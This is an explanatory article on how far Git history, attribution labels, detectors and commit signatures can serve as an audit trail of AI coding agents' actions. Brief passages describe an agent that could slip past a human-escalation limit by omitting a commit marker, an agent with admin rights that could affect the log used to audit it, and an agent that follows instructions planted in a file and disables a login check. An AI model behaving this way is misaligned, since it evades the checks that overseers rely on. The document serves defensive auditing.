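# Git history as an audit trail of AI agent actions: attribution, commit signing and history rewriting

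## What Git records and what an audit trail needs

Git is a version control system, a program that stores successive versions of a set of files and records when each version was made and who claims to have made it. The files and their history together form a repository. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about 94% of developers used Git. Many organisations keep their server configuration in Git as well as their program code, so editing a text file can change a running service.

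AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running commands and editing files, now write some of the content in these repositories. When something breaks, people often look first at the Git history to find out what an agent did. They are using it as an audit trail, a record from which someone who was not present can reconstruct what happened and who did it. Git's developers built it to help programmers share work rather than for auditing, and it meets only some of an auditor's needs.

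### A repository with three commits

Take a small repository that holds the configuration of a web shop. One file, `service.yaml`, sets how many copies of the shop's web server should run. The repository has a single branch (a named line of work) called `main`, and three commits, or saved states:

- **A**: Maya, an engineer, creates `service.yaml` with the line `copies: 2`.
- **B**: an AI agent, preparing the shop for a sale at Maya's request, changes the line to `copies: 20`.
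- **C**: Maya adds a `README.md` that explains the file.

A commit is a snapshot of every file in the repository. Git's reference page on its data model lists the required fields: the ID of a tree, the IDs of any parent commits, an author with a time, a committer with a time, and a message. A tree represents a folder and lists its file names with the ID of each file's contents. The parent is the commit that came directly before, so A has none, B's parent is A, and C's parent is B. A commit that merges two lines of work has two or more parents. The author and committer are text that Git takes from the user's settings. Git does not store the edit, so when Maya asks what the agent changed in B, Git compares snapshots A and B.

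The ID of a commit is its commit hash. A hash function turns input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same string. The chapter on objects in Git's handbook shows the recipe: Git takes the type of the object, a space, the length of the content and a zero byte, appends the content, and runs the whole through the function. The result is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits. Since a tree contains the hashes of its files, and a commit contains the hashes of its tree and its parents, each hash depends on everything beneath it. Leaving out the header, and writing H for the hash function:

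```
hash(A) = H(tree of A, no parent, author, committer, message)
hash(B) = H(tree of B, hash(A),   author, committer, message)
hash(C) = H(tree of C, hash(B),   author, committer, message)
```

The handbook builds a real repository with this structure. Its three commits have hashes beginning with fdf4fc3, cac0cab and 1a410ef, and the third commit's parent field contains the full hash of the second.

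Suppose someone wants B to read `copies: 12`. Changing the file's contents changes its hash, which changes the tree's hash and then the commit's. Git leaves B in place and creates a new commit, B′. C still has B as its parent, so Git also has to create a C′ if Maya's README is to follow B′. The same would happen if the editor only corrected a spelling mistake in B's message. C and C′ would then have the same files, message and names, but their hashes would differ because their parents do. A keeps its hash because it doesn't refer to B.

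*Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "snowball effect", because every commit descended from the altered one gets a new identity. The effect is inconvenient for programmers but useful to auditors. Someone who wrote down the hash of C on Friday can recompute it on Monday from the contents of the repository. If the two hashes match, A, B and C are exactly as they were on Friday. The same check works for a history of a million commits.

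The strength of the guarantee depends on the hash function. Git originally used SHA-1, and on 23 February 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical collision, two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. According to Git's plan for replacing SHA-1, versions from 2.13.0 on use a hardened form that resists this particular attack, but the plan still describes SHA-1 as weak. In late 2018 the project chose SHA-256 as the successor. The switch has been slow. Git's list of breaking changes includes making SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0, and GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) reports that the developers now plan to release that version in spring 2027. When that article appeared, GitLab had supported SHA-256 for about a year and GitHub had announced a private beta. An auditor should know about the weakness, but a missing agent commit is much more likely to have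 an ordinary cause than to be the result of a collision.

### Commits stay, refs move

Commit hashes are 40 digits long and hard to remember, so Git lets people attach names, called refs, to commits. The branch `main` is a ref, and in the simplest case it is a small text file containing the hash of commit C. When Maya adds a commit D, Git replaces C's hash in that file with D's and leaves C itself unchanged.

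A ref can also point to an earlier commit. In the chapter on references in Git's handbook, a new branch, `test`, points to the middle one of the same three commits, so its log lists only two. The third commit still exists, but Git builds a log by starting at the ref and following parent links, which lead only to earlier commits.

If `main` moved from C back to A, a reader of `main` would see a single commit by Maya and no sign of the agent's work. B would still be in the repository's store, unaltered, but it would no longer be reachable from `main`. Git calls a commit reachable if it can find it by following parent links from some ref. If no other ref or reflog led to B, Git could eventually delete it.

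Git's reflog records each movement of a ref, with a commit hash, a time and a short description. These details would be useful in an audit, but according to Git's data model page, a reflog covers only the local copy of the repository, Git does not share it with other copies, and its entries expire. If an agent works in a temporary container, its reflog is lost when the container is deleted.

Tags need the same caution. A tag is a ref that usually marks a release, such as `v1.0`. The handbook describes it as a reference that never moves, but the data model page describes tags only as "usually not changed". The second description is safer for an auditor to rely on because Git can point a tag at another commit. Anyone who needs to know later which files a release contained should record the commit hash along with the tag.

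Git commits are immutable, but a branch can be moved to point to different commits. Most people who want to know what happened in a repository read a branch, so the common description of Git history as immutable can mislead them.

### From a commit to a production system

Teams usually keep a shared copy of the repository on a forge, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that hosts Git repositories and adds accounts, reviews and access rules. Sending commits to that copy is called a push. Git itself cannot express a rule that Maya may write to `main` and the agent may not. Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that users therefore depend on whatever access rules their forge offers.

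A pull request (GitLab's term is merge request) is a proposal on the forge to merge the commits of one branch into another. Before anyone merges, colleagues can read the changes, comment and approve, and automated tests can run. Commonly, an agent pushes its commit to its own branch and opens a pull request, and a person decides whether the commit goes into `main`. The forge stores the approvals and comments in its database, not in commit B, so someone who copies only the repository's commits will not have them.

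A GitOps controller is a program, such as Argo CD or Flux, that reads the desired state of a system from a repository and applies it to the running system. Once B is on `main`, the controller finds `copies: 20` in the repository and two copies in production, so it starts eighteen more. The agent only had to get one line onto `main`. It has not logged in to the production system and may hold no credentials for it. The controller would also apply a line that opens a network port or switches off a login check, so anyone deciding how much access to give an agent should treat the right to change this repository as a right to operate production.

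### Five tests of an audit trail

A record of an agent's actions must pass five tests before an auditor can rely on it. Git without a forge passes only one of them, and only under certain conditions.

| Test | Requirement | Git without a forge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every action that matters leaves an entry | Open: only committed states of files do |
| Attribution | Each entry identifies who or what acted, and others cannot easily fake it | Open: the names are text from the user's settings |
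| Integrity | Nobody can alter, reorder or remove entries unnoticed | Met for any history whose latest hash the auditor already knows |
| Retention | Entries last for as long as someone may need them | Open: Git may delete unreachable commits |
| Independence | The party under audit does not control the record | Open: the agent writes its own commits |

An auditor who first sees the repository after the rewrite finds A, B′ and C′ on `main`, and nothing in those three commits shows that B ever existed. Every hash is correct, and the altered history is as consistent as the original. To detect the change, the auditor needs the hash of the old C, or a copy of the old history, from somewhere else. Rapaport and colleagues faced this problem when they studied rewritten histories. Because a repository no longer provides the earlier version after a rewrite, they had to work from Software Heritage,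 a public archive that takes repeated snapshots of public repositories.

A saved hash also lets an auditor verify only its own commit and the ones before it. An auditor who has the hash of commit B can confirm that A and B are intact, but cannot tell whether a commit C followed and was later removed. It therefore makes sense to save the latest hash often, somewhere the agent cannot write.

Git retains history somewhat better in practice than the table suggests, because an ordinary copy of a repository includes all the history reachable from its branches. If Maya's laptop has a copy from last week, B may survive there after it has gone from the forge. But nobody promised to keep that laptop, and an organisation that must answer questions about an agent's work two years later needs a more reliable way to keep the history than its engineers' copies.

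Git partly addresses the problem of attribution by letting a person or program sign commits cryptographically. Signing is optional, and Git has no mechanism for deciding which keys to trust.

Agents differ from most other things people audit with Git on the test of independence, because the agent that wrote commit B also wrote its message and supplied its author name and timestamp. This can cause trouble even without deceit. An agent that describes its own work in two lines will leave things out, as people do, possibly including the step that an investigator later cares about.

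A forge helps considerably because it authenticates the account behind each push and keeps an activity log that an agent with an ordinary account cannot edit. Yelgundhalli and colleagues object that users must then trust the forge instead, since a malicious or compromised forge can drop, reorder or alter log entries, and users have no way to check the log. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on who is being audited. GitHub's log is probably independent enough to show what an agent with limited rights did there, because the company has no stake in the answer. The objection matters more when a company runs its own forge and has given the agent administrator rights on it, because the agent may then be able to affect the log used to audit it.

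### What Git never records

Git falls furthest short of an audit trail in completeness, and no hash or signature narrows that gap. Before committing B, the agent reads `service.yaml` and, while looking for last year's sales figures, also opens a file of customer records. It runs a load test, sets `copies` to 200, sees the test fail, and tries 20. The only trace of this in the history of `main` is a snapshot in which the line reads `copies: 20`.

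Git does not record the commands an agent runs, so it has no entry for the load test. It also does not record which files an agent reads, so the lack of any mention of the customer records in the history does not show whether the agent opened them. The value 200 is missing because the agent never committed it. If the agent had staged the file with that value in it, which means marking the file's contents for the next commit, Git would still have stored those contents as an object on the agent's machine. But the object would carry no file name, time or author, and a later push of B would not send it to the forge. To learn about any of these steps, an investigator needs the session log, which is the record of an agent's instructions, reasoning output and tool calls during one task. Git does not produce this log, so whoever runs the agent has to keep it.

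Git also doesn't record changes made directly to the running system. Suppose the agent does have credentials for production and starts the extra copies with a command instead of a commit. Production now runs 20 copies, but `main` still has `copies: 2` and every hash matches. A GitOps controller may detect the mismatch and restore the count to two, but any trace of what happened is then in the records of the controller and the production system.

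Finally, a Git commit records an author and a committer, but not which account pushed it to the forge or when it arrived. If Maya wrote a commit on Monday and the agent pushed it on Thursday with its own credentials, the commit would be identical, hash included, to one Maya had pushed herself.

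## Whom a commit names: people, bots and co-authors

A commit has room for two names. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever created the commit. They differ when, say, a colleague emails Maya a correction and she commits it for him, but in most commits they are the same. If the agent made commit B while running on Maya's laptop, Git would probably store something like this:

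```
tree 8f3a61c…
parent 27d90be…
author Maya <maya@shop.example> 1790640000 +0000
committer Maya <maya@shop.example> 1790640000 +0000

Raise copies to 20 for the sale
```

DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the copy of Git already installed on the computer and follows the user's Git configuration. The commit therefore carries Maya's name and email address, even though she typed none of it.

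A few lines of configuration can change the names on a commit. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) recommends doing this so that an agent's work doesn't appear under a person's name. The recipe sets four environment variables, which are values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Two of them change the author's and committer's names to "Claude Code", and the other two change both email addresses to a no-reply address at Anthropic. The log then lists Claude Code as the author of new commits. The fields are weak evidence of who made a commit, because the recipe needs no password or key from Anthropic and Git would have accepted any other text.

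A forge doesn't normally check the names either. It can't require the author to match the account that pushes the commit, because people often push their colleagues' commits. GitHub compares the email address in a commit with its users' addresses, and if it finds a match, it shows that user's name and picture beside the commit. This makes the author field look more reliable than it is. Maya's picture next to commit B means only that B contains her email address, not that she or even her account pushed it.

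For that, an auditor needs the forge's activity log, which names the pusher, the account that sent the commit.

To credit more than one author, people add a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message, such as `Co-authored-by:` followed by a name and an email address. According to GitHub's *Required co-author information*, the commit counts as a co-author's contribution only if the address belongs to that person's GitHub account. Anyone who knows the address can write the trailer, so it doesn't prove that the person contributed.

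### Three ways to give an agent access

The forge records which account pushed a commit, so its record can distinguish the agent from a person only if the agent has its own account. On GitHub, an agent can act through a person's credentials, a machine user (an ordinary account reserved for a program), or a GitHub App (a registered program that acts under its own bot account).

| Arrangement | What the records show | What the team can revoke | Who answers for the change |
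|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's credentials | Maya as author, committer and pusher, unless the agent adds a label | Her token or key, possibly interrupting her own work | Maya, even for changes she never saw |
| Machine user | The agent's account as pusher, and as author if someone configures it | The account, without affecting Maya | Whoever set up the account; the person who gave the task may be missing |
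| GitHub App | A bot account as pusher, and as author if someone configures it | The app's access to one repository or to all of them | Whoever installed the app; the person who gave the task may be missing |

An agent running in Maya's terminal uses her credentials by default, with no setup. Suppose the team discovers in October that the agent has been making harmful changes since August. They will want a list of everything it pushed, but the forge can only list what Maya's account pushed. If she gave the agent a separate token, she can revoke it and keep working, but the agent's pushes still appear under her account.

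A machine user solves this problem for one agent, but if five agents share the account, an investigator again has to guess which one made a change. Machine users also tend to have tokens or keys that stay valid for months, so a team needs to know where each token or key is stored. GitHub's terms of service make the person who set up the account responsible for what it does, so a team may want to check whether that person has left the company.

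A GitHub App uses a private key instead of a password to request tokens, each limited to certain repositories and permissions. GitHub's tokens for an installed app expire after an hour, so one that leaks into a log file is soon useless. A leaked private key is more dangerous because anyone who has it can keep requesting new tokens until the owner deletes the key.

Neither kind of account determines by itself which names appear in the commit. If the agent pushes as a machine user from a computer that has Maya's Git settings, the history will still name her as author and committer, and only the forge's log will show the agent's account. Before giving an agent its own account, a team can check which address is configured on the agent's machine by running `git config user.email`, the command given in GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors*. If it prints an employee's address, the agent's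 commits will normally carry that address.

A bot account can also hide who asked for a change. If commit B comes from `shop-agent[bot]`, a reader learns that an agent wrote it but not that Maya asked for it, which her credentials would have shown. An agent cannot be held accountable for a change, so the record also needs to name a person.

### Copilot's commits and their session logs

GitHub's own agent, the Copilot cloud agent, records both. It works on GitHub's servers, where it takes a task, edits the files in a temporary environment and pushes the result. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes the resulting commits: Copilot is the author, the person who started the task is a co-author, and the message includes a link to the session log. GitHub also signs the commits. Had Maya given the web shop task to Copilot, the message of commit B would look roughly like this:

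```
Raise copies to 20 for the sale

Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log)
Co-authored-by: Maya <maya@shop.example>
```

In March 2026, GitHub added the `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer, which links to a log of the agent's reasoning output and the tools it used to understand the repository, make changes and test them. In the web shop, an investigator could follow the link from B and find the load test and the abandoned value of 200.

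GitHub's announcement, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, calls the trailer a "permanent link". The link is as permanent as the commit, because the trailer is part of the message that the commit hash covers. But the hash doesn't cover the log itself, which is on GitHub's servers, so GitHub could alter or remove the log without changing commit B's hash.

GitHub lets users archive a cloud session, which takes it off their list, but not delete it, so the person who gave the agent a bad instruction can't remove the evidence that way. Anyone with access to the repository can see the session. However, the documentation gives no retention period for the logs. An organisation that must be able to explain a change five years later shouldn't treat "permanent" as a promise to keep them that long, and should get a retention period in writing or save its own copies.

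An auditor may also be unable to open a log that still exists. An outside auditor may have a copy of a private repository but no account that can open its sessions, or the company may have moved its commits to another forge without the logs. In either case the trailer still identifies the session, which helps if someone has kept a copy of the log. Otherwise the auditor has only Copilot's name, Maya's name and the changed files, without the instructions or the tool calls.

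The link matters even to people with full access, because GitHub's plain-language search of past sessions covers only those the user started. Someone investigating a colleague's task will probably have to follow the link from each commit to its log.

Sessions on a developer's own computer leave weaker evidence. Users can delete local Copilot sessions, and colleagues can't see them unless the user shares them. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* listed a default of 30 days for keeping chat transcripts on the user's machine. Under that default, an investigation that begins six weeks after a commit could find no transcript, so anyone who relies on transcripts should check the current setting.

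### Default labels and how they change

Most agents that run on a developer's computer put their label in a commit trailer and leave the author field unchanged. Claude Code adds a `Co-Authored-By` line with the model's name, such as Claude Opus 5.5. One line in the settings turns this off, according to the personal blog VelvetShark. The blog gives mundane reasons for doing so: a personal project, rules at work, or not wanting an AI in one's contribution graph. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that anyone meant to hide something.

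Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for the terminal, also adds a co-author trailer by default and lets users replace or remove it. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how to set the text separately for each working mode, with a label for automated pipelines and none for exploratory work. The same developer can then produce both labelled and unlabelled agent commits. Vaughan also suggests keeping the configuration file in the repository so that everyone on the project gets the same label and can review changes to the file.

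Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, labels commits differently depending on where the agent runs. According to a reply in the Cursor support forum thread *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*, agents in the editor and the terminal add `Made-with: Cursor`, which users can turn off, while agents in Cursor's cloud add `Co-authored-by: Cursor`, which users could not turn off when the reply appeared. An auditor who searches only for co-author lines would miss commits made by agents in the editor and the terminal.

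Cursor's attribution switches have not worked reliably. Another thread, *Attribution settings not working*, lists separate settings for the editor and the terminal program, and a known bug that made Cursor ignore the user's choice in two other editors, JetBrains and Zed. In *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, a user of version 3.8.23 complains that Cursor kept committing as `cursoragent` after they had switched attribution off. These bugs inconvenience users by leaving unwanted attribution labels in the history, but they don't harm an audit.

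A more serious problem arose in 2026 with `git.addAICoAuthor`, the setting that controls whether VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, names Copilot as co-author. According to heise online's news report *WTF*, Microsoft set the default to `all`, so the editor added the trailer whenever Copilot had helped, from completing a line to carrying out a whole task. Some users deleted the trailer from their commit message but found it there again after publishing. The editor also added it to commits in which Copilot had played no part. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reports that the team member who had approved the change apologised, and that a fix turned the setting off by default and corrected the faulty detection.

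Horikawa, Li and colleagues note in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that this default changed in three consecutive releases. The meaning of a commit's Copilot label, or of its absence, therefore depends on the VS Code version. Under the faulty default, `Co-authored-by: Copilot` could mean that an agent wrote the commit, that Copilot completed a single line, or that it contributed nothing. With the default off, a commit written largely by Copilot may carry no label. Someone comparing the two periods could mistake the change of setting for a change in how much people used AI.

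### An audit in which the answer was known

The number of agent commits that lack a label is usually unknown, because people count agent commits by their labels. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, could count the unlabelled ones because they knew where every commit had come from. MIP\*=RE is a theorem in quantum complexity theory. The team had AI agents rewrite the proof of one of its main components in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The team reports that agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean and made every commit in the repository. People set the goals, resolved discrepancies between the formal proof and the published one, and audited the result.

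The team then examined the 2,778 commits reachable from a snapshot from 24 June 2026. They grouped the names each author had used and looked for agents in the author field and in co-author trailers.

| What the commit shows | Commits |
|---|---|
| An agent's account as author | 464 |
| A person's account as author, with an agent in a trailer | 324 |
| A person's account as author, with no agent named | 1,990 |

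Only 788 commits (28.4%) carried any sign of an agent. A reader using the author field alone would have credited people with 2,314 commits (83.3% of the total), although people had made none.

In the early phase, the agents ran in terminals on the researchers' own computers, where they inherited the default Git credentials and committed without trailers. Nobody was trying to disguise who made the commits. The team set up bot identities and trailers only later, when the early commits were already in the history.

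GitHub's records had the same defect. Lu and colleagues also collected review comments that people and programs had left on GitHub. Of 790 replies to line comments, 782 came from user accounts but were posted by agents using the developers' GitHub credentials. GitHub had authenticated those accounts correctly, but an outsider would have seen hundreds of replies that appeared to come from people, when agents were answering automated reviewers.

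Commit labels can also affect work in progress. One of the project's safeguards stopped automatic repairs and handed the problem to a person after five consecutive commits with a repair marker in the subject line. Any commit without a marker reset the count, so an agent that left it out could have continued past the limit. A team that builds a control on commit messages should check what happens when the label is missing.

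The 28.4% figure comes from one unusual project and depends heavily on when the team configured its agents, so other repositories may label a different share of their agent commits. But running an agent in one's own terminal is common, and the project shows how many commits this can leave unlabelled even when the people involved are happy to disclose everything.

### Counting the labelled commits

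Researchers who study agents on GitHub mostly rely on these labels. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 for the names of known agents in the author and co-author fields. They found 48,563 agent commits, checked 500 by hand and judged that all had been correctly identified.

That check shows that a commit with an agent's name on it usually comes from an agent. It can't show how many agent commits have no name on them, because the researchers drew the 500 from the commits their search had found. The study's repository counts are a hint that such unnamed commits exist. All 2,168 repositories had files that configure an agent, such as standing instructions for Claude Code, but only 1,219 had a commit labelled as an agent's. In the other 949, people may have used agents without labels, committed the agent's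 work themselves, or set up an agent and hardly used it.

### Can a detector restore the labels?

If agents write differently from people, a program might recognise their commits without a label. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public repositories. They used labels to identify the work of five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules), removed the labels from the text, and trained detectors to tell these commits from the rest. They tested each detector on repositories that were not in its training data.

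The best detector used the words in the commit message and in the changed lines, and it reached an AUC of 0.859. This means it had about an 86% chance of giving a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. That sounds good, since guessing at random would give 50% and a perfect detector would give 100%.

But an auditor has to judge individual commits, which means choosing a score above which to flag a commit as an agent's. At the score the researchers had chosen beforehand, using separate data, the detector flagged 49.7% of the agent commits (its recall), and only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were labelled as an agent's (its precision).

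The reason is that agent commits were rare. The test set contained 2,704,768 commits, of which 2,544,682 counted as human and 160,086 as an agent's, a share of 0.059. From the published precision and recall one can work out that the detector flagged about 6.3% of the human commits. In a batch of 1,000 commits with the same proportions, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
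| Agent commits | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Human commits | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

Only 29 of the 88 flags are right, or 33%. The detector makes a mistake on a small fraction of the human commits, but there are sixteen times as many of them, so the mistakes outnumber the hits. In general:

```
precision = (recall × share) / (recall × share + false-alarm rate × (1 − share))
          = (0.497 × 0.059) / (0.497 × 0.059 + 0.063 × 0.941)
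          ≈ 0.33
```

The AUC does not reflect this because it always compares one agent commit with one human commit, however rare agent commits are. If the batch contained 500 of each, the same detector with the same cut-off would flag about 249 agent commits and 31 human ones, giving a precision of 0.89. A test on a balanced sample can therefore make a detector look ready for use when most of the commits it flagged in a real repository would be human.

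Even when the researchers selected only the 1% of commits that another of their detectors scored highest, precision was only 0.316, and the selection included just 5.3% of the agent commits. A large language model did no better. Given 16 examples, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.802 on a smaller sample, and its estimated precision at the real share of agent commits was 0.143.

The detectors may be better than these figures suggest. Horikawa and colleagues had to count a commit as human if it carried no recognised sign of AI help and did not come from a known bot. The 1,990 unlabelled commits in the MIP\*=RE project would all count as human under that rule. Some of the false alarms may therefore be agent commits that the detector recognised correctly. The researchers say they don't know whether labelling errors make their results look better or worse, and they plan to inspect the highest-scoring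 "human" commits by hand. This is little help to an auditor, because nobody yet knows how often a flag on an unlabelled commit is right.

The detectors are also a weak basis for attribution because they mostly recognise long messages. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. Among commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. An agent told to write short messages would be hard to detect, and a person who writes long, careful ones would be suspected of using an agent.

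Detectors trained on some agents also did badly on others. The word-based detector scored 0.524 on Claude Code, barely above chance, when its training data contained no Claude Code commits. Performance also varied over time. One model trained on commits from June 2025 reached an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August. The researchers suspect the dip came from a change in the standard text that Copilot's pull requests leave in commit messages. If so, the detector had partly learned a template that GitHub could change at any time.

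### Why an earlier study reported 97.2%

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) seems to contradict all this. It reports an F1 score of 97.2% for its model, and F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Ghaleb concludes that such a model could flag likely AI-generated pull requests and help projects enforce their rules on AI use.

Ghaleb gave the model a much easier problem, which was to identify which of five known agents had written each of 33,580 pull requests. If the model were given a pull request that Maya wrote by hand, it would have to attribute it to Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code. The 97.2% therefore doesn't measure how often the model would attribute a person's work to an agent.

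The pull requests also gave the model more information than a single commit does, including titles, descriptions and patterns across several commits. The headline F1 mostly reflects the most common agent, Codex, which accounted for 64.9% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise, with an F1 of 0.99. The model found only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests, and its F1 for that agent was 0.67. Weighting each agent equally would lower the average F1 to about 0.89.

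Ghaleb's result may still be useful to someone who already knows that an agent wrote a change and wants to know which one. It doesn't help with the more common question of whether an agent was involved at all. Horikawa and colleagues recommend answering that question by recording the agent at the time of the commit, and using detectors only to decide which commits to look at first. They suggest that projects require a disclosure trailer and check for it with an automated test. Such a test can reject a commit that has no declaration, but it can't detect a false declaration of "no AI used". A team that controls its own agents can do better by giving each one a separate account and keeping its employees' credentials off the machines where the agents run.

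## What a commit signature proves

A separate account for each agent lets the forge record which agent pushed a commit, but that record stays on the forge. A cryptographic signature is part of the commit, so it is copied along with the repository. It is also much harder to fake than an author name, because making one requires the signer's private key.

A signer has a private key, which is a number they keep hidden, and a matching public key, which they can give to anyone. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a piece of text, and the public key to check whether the signature fits the text. Git leaves both jobs to outside programs. By default it calls GPG, an encryption tool. Since version 2.34 it can also call OpenSSH, so developers can sign with the SSH keys that many already use to log in to servers. Large organisations sometimes use X.509 certificates instead, and a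 tool called gitsign avoids long-lived keys.

### From the commit to the signature

Suppose Maya makes commit B herself and signs it with `git commit -S`. Git first assembles the commit as usual. It passes the commit's text, the payload, to GPG or OpenSSH and gets a signature back. It then inserts the signature as an extra header called `gpgsig`, a name it uses for SSH signatures too, and hashes the completed commit:

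```
payload   = tree of B, hash(A), author, committer, message
signature = Sign(private key, payload)
hash(B)   = H(payload with the signature inserted)
```

To check B, an auditor runs `git verify-commit`. Git separates the signature from the payload and passes both to GPG or OpenSSH. If anyone has changed a single character of the payload, the check fails.

The payload represents the files only by the hash of the tree, so the signature protects `service.yaml` only as well as Git's hash function does. According to Courtès (2022), Bitcoin Core's developers avoid relying on SHA-1 for this by putting a SHA-512 hash of the tree in the message of each commit they sign. The payload also contains the parent's hash, so a signature on C fixes the contents of B, although it doesn't show who made B. Commit signatures don't cover refs, so they can't show which branch a commit was meant for.

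A commit's hash covers the whole commit, including its signature, while the signature covers everything except itself. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that the same signature can be written in more than one way, so one signed payload can appear under several commit hashes, each of which GitHub marks as verified. A saved hash still identifies the commit it was computed from, but a team that blocks a harmful commit by its hash should also look for commits with the same tree and message under other hashes.

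The lower-case option, `git commit -s`, adds the trailer `Signed-off-by: Maya <maya@shop.example>` without using a key. Like a co-author line, the trailer proves nothing about the person it names. According to Git's documentation, its meaning depends on the project. In some projects, it certifies that the committer has the right to submit the work under the project's licence.

Agents can also get signing wrong. In the forum thread *Cursor agent*, a user wanted to contribute to projects that required signed commits for legal reasons. When told to sign with the user's email address, Cursor changed the address in Git's settings, which adds neither a signature nor a sign-off, and then hung.

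### Whose key is it?

A successful signature check shows which key signed the commit. Git has no list that matches keys to people, so whoever verifies the commit has to supply one.

Git doesn't require a commit's signer to match its author or committer. In the example in Git's manual page on signature formats, the author is "A U Thor", the committer is "C O Mitter", and GPG reports a good signature from "Eris Discordia". GPG also warns that nothing shows the signature belongs to the key's supposed owner.

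The name and email address in a GPG key are whatever its creator typed in. Other people can check the owner's identity and certify the key with their own signatures, which GPG uses to calculate how far to trust the key. By default, however, `git verify-commit` also accepts keys whose trust level is undefined. An auditor who relies on GPG signatures should raise this requirement with the `gpg.minTrustLevel` setting.

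With SSH keys, the verifier keeps a file of allowed signers that pairs each public key with an identity. The web shop's file might contain:

```
maya@shop.example         ssh-ed25519 (Maya's public key)
shop-agent@shop.example   ssh-ed25519 (the agent's public key)
```

If an SSH key is missing from the allowed signers file, `git verify-commit` fails even when the signature matches the payload. A team can keep this file in the repository, and if the repository accepts only signed commits, only holders of a listed key can change it. If one of those keys belongs to an agent, the agent could add keys too, so the team should require a person's approval for changes to the file or keep it outside the repository.

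An outsider may not be able to build such a list. In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) studied signatures in a collection of 5.87 billion commits and looked up 398 randomly chosen personal GPG keys on a public key server. The server had only 78 of them, and only 39 of those carried an email address that matched the commit's author.

A known key may not identify a single author. Mockus examined keys linked to two names that an existing database treated as different people, and found that 71.9% of the pairs had no similarity in name or email address. Mockus takes these to be two people sharing a key. Some could be maintainers who signed commits containing a colleague's work, since the study looked at author names and the committer is the one who signs. In either case, an auditor can't safely infer the author from the key.

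### Four signed commits

A valid signature shows only that a holder of the key, meaning any person or program able to use the private key, signed the commit object. Four versions of commit B illustrate how much this leaves unproven.

**The agent uses Maya's key.** Maya has configured Git to sign every commit, and the agent runs in her terminal. Her key has a passphrase, but GPG normally keeps the key unlocked for some time after she types it. If the agent commits during that time, B gets a valid signature from Maya's key without her seeing the change. The claim is true, because the agent was able to use the key, but almost every reader will conclude that Maya made the commit. She could easily have disputed an unsigned commit in her name. To prevent this, she can keep her signing key off the agent's machine, or store it on a hardware device that needs a touch for every signature.

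**The agent has its own key.** The signature distinguishes the agent's commits from Maya's only if nothing else can use the key. A key that every job on a build server can read has the same weakness as a shared account. An investigator will need a record of where the team kept the key and which programs could use it on the day in question.

When a bot asks GitHub to create a commit, GitHub can sign it with GitHub's own key. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* says the request must be authenticated as coming from the bot and must not supply its own author, committer or signature. The agent never has a signing key that could be stolen, but someone who stole the bot's access token could request signed commits until the token expired. The signature shows that GitHub accepted the request as the bot's, and an auditor has to rely on GitHub's login checks for evidence that the request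 came from the bot.

**The content is harmful.** Suppose the agent uses its own well-protected key to sign a version of B that switches off the shop's login check. Perhaps it misunderstood Maya or followed an instruction that someone had planted in a file it read. The signature is still valid. It shows that nobody has altered the commit since the agent signed it, which will help the investigation later, but it gives no reason to deploy the change, a decision that requires review and testing.

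### GitHub's "Verified" badge

Few people run `git verify-commit`, and most look instead for the green "Verified" badge that GitHub shows beside a commit whose signature passes its check. To check a GPG or SSH signature, GitHub looks for the matching public key among those that users have added to their accounts. A signed commit that fails the check gets the label "Unverified", and an unsigned one normally gets no label.

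The badge looks the same whoever holds the private key:

| How someone makes the commit | Who holds the private key | What the badge supports |
|---|---|---|
| Maya signs on her laptop | Maya, and any program that can use her key | A key on Maya's account signed it |
| An agent signs with a key on a machine user's account | Whoever runs the agent | A key on that account signed it |
| Maya edits a file on GitHub's website | GitHub | GitHub made the commit for someone logged in as Maya |
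| A bot asks GitHub to create the commit | GitHub | GitHub accepted the request as the bot's |

The check also applies to the committer rather than the author. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) lists GitHub's reasons for refusing to verify a signature, which include a key that isn't on any account and a committer's email address that doesn't match the key or that its owner hasn't confirmed. None of the listed reasons involves the author's address. A commit can therefore name Maya as author and carry a valid badge for someone else's signature, so a reader should check the committer too.

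GitHub's vigilant mode, which is off by default, offers some protection against this. If Maya turns it on, GitHub labels unsigned commits in her name "Unverified", whether an agent on her laptop made them or she forgot to sign them herself. It labels a commit "Partially verified" if the commit names her as author but has someone else's valid signature.

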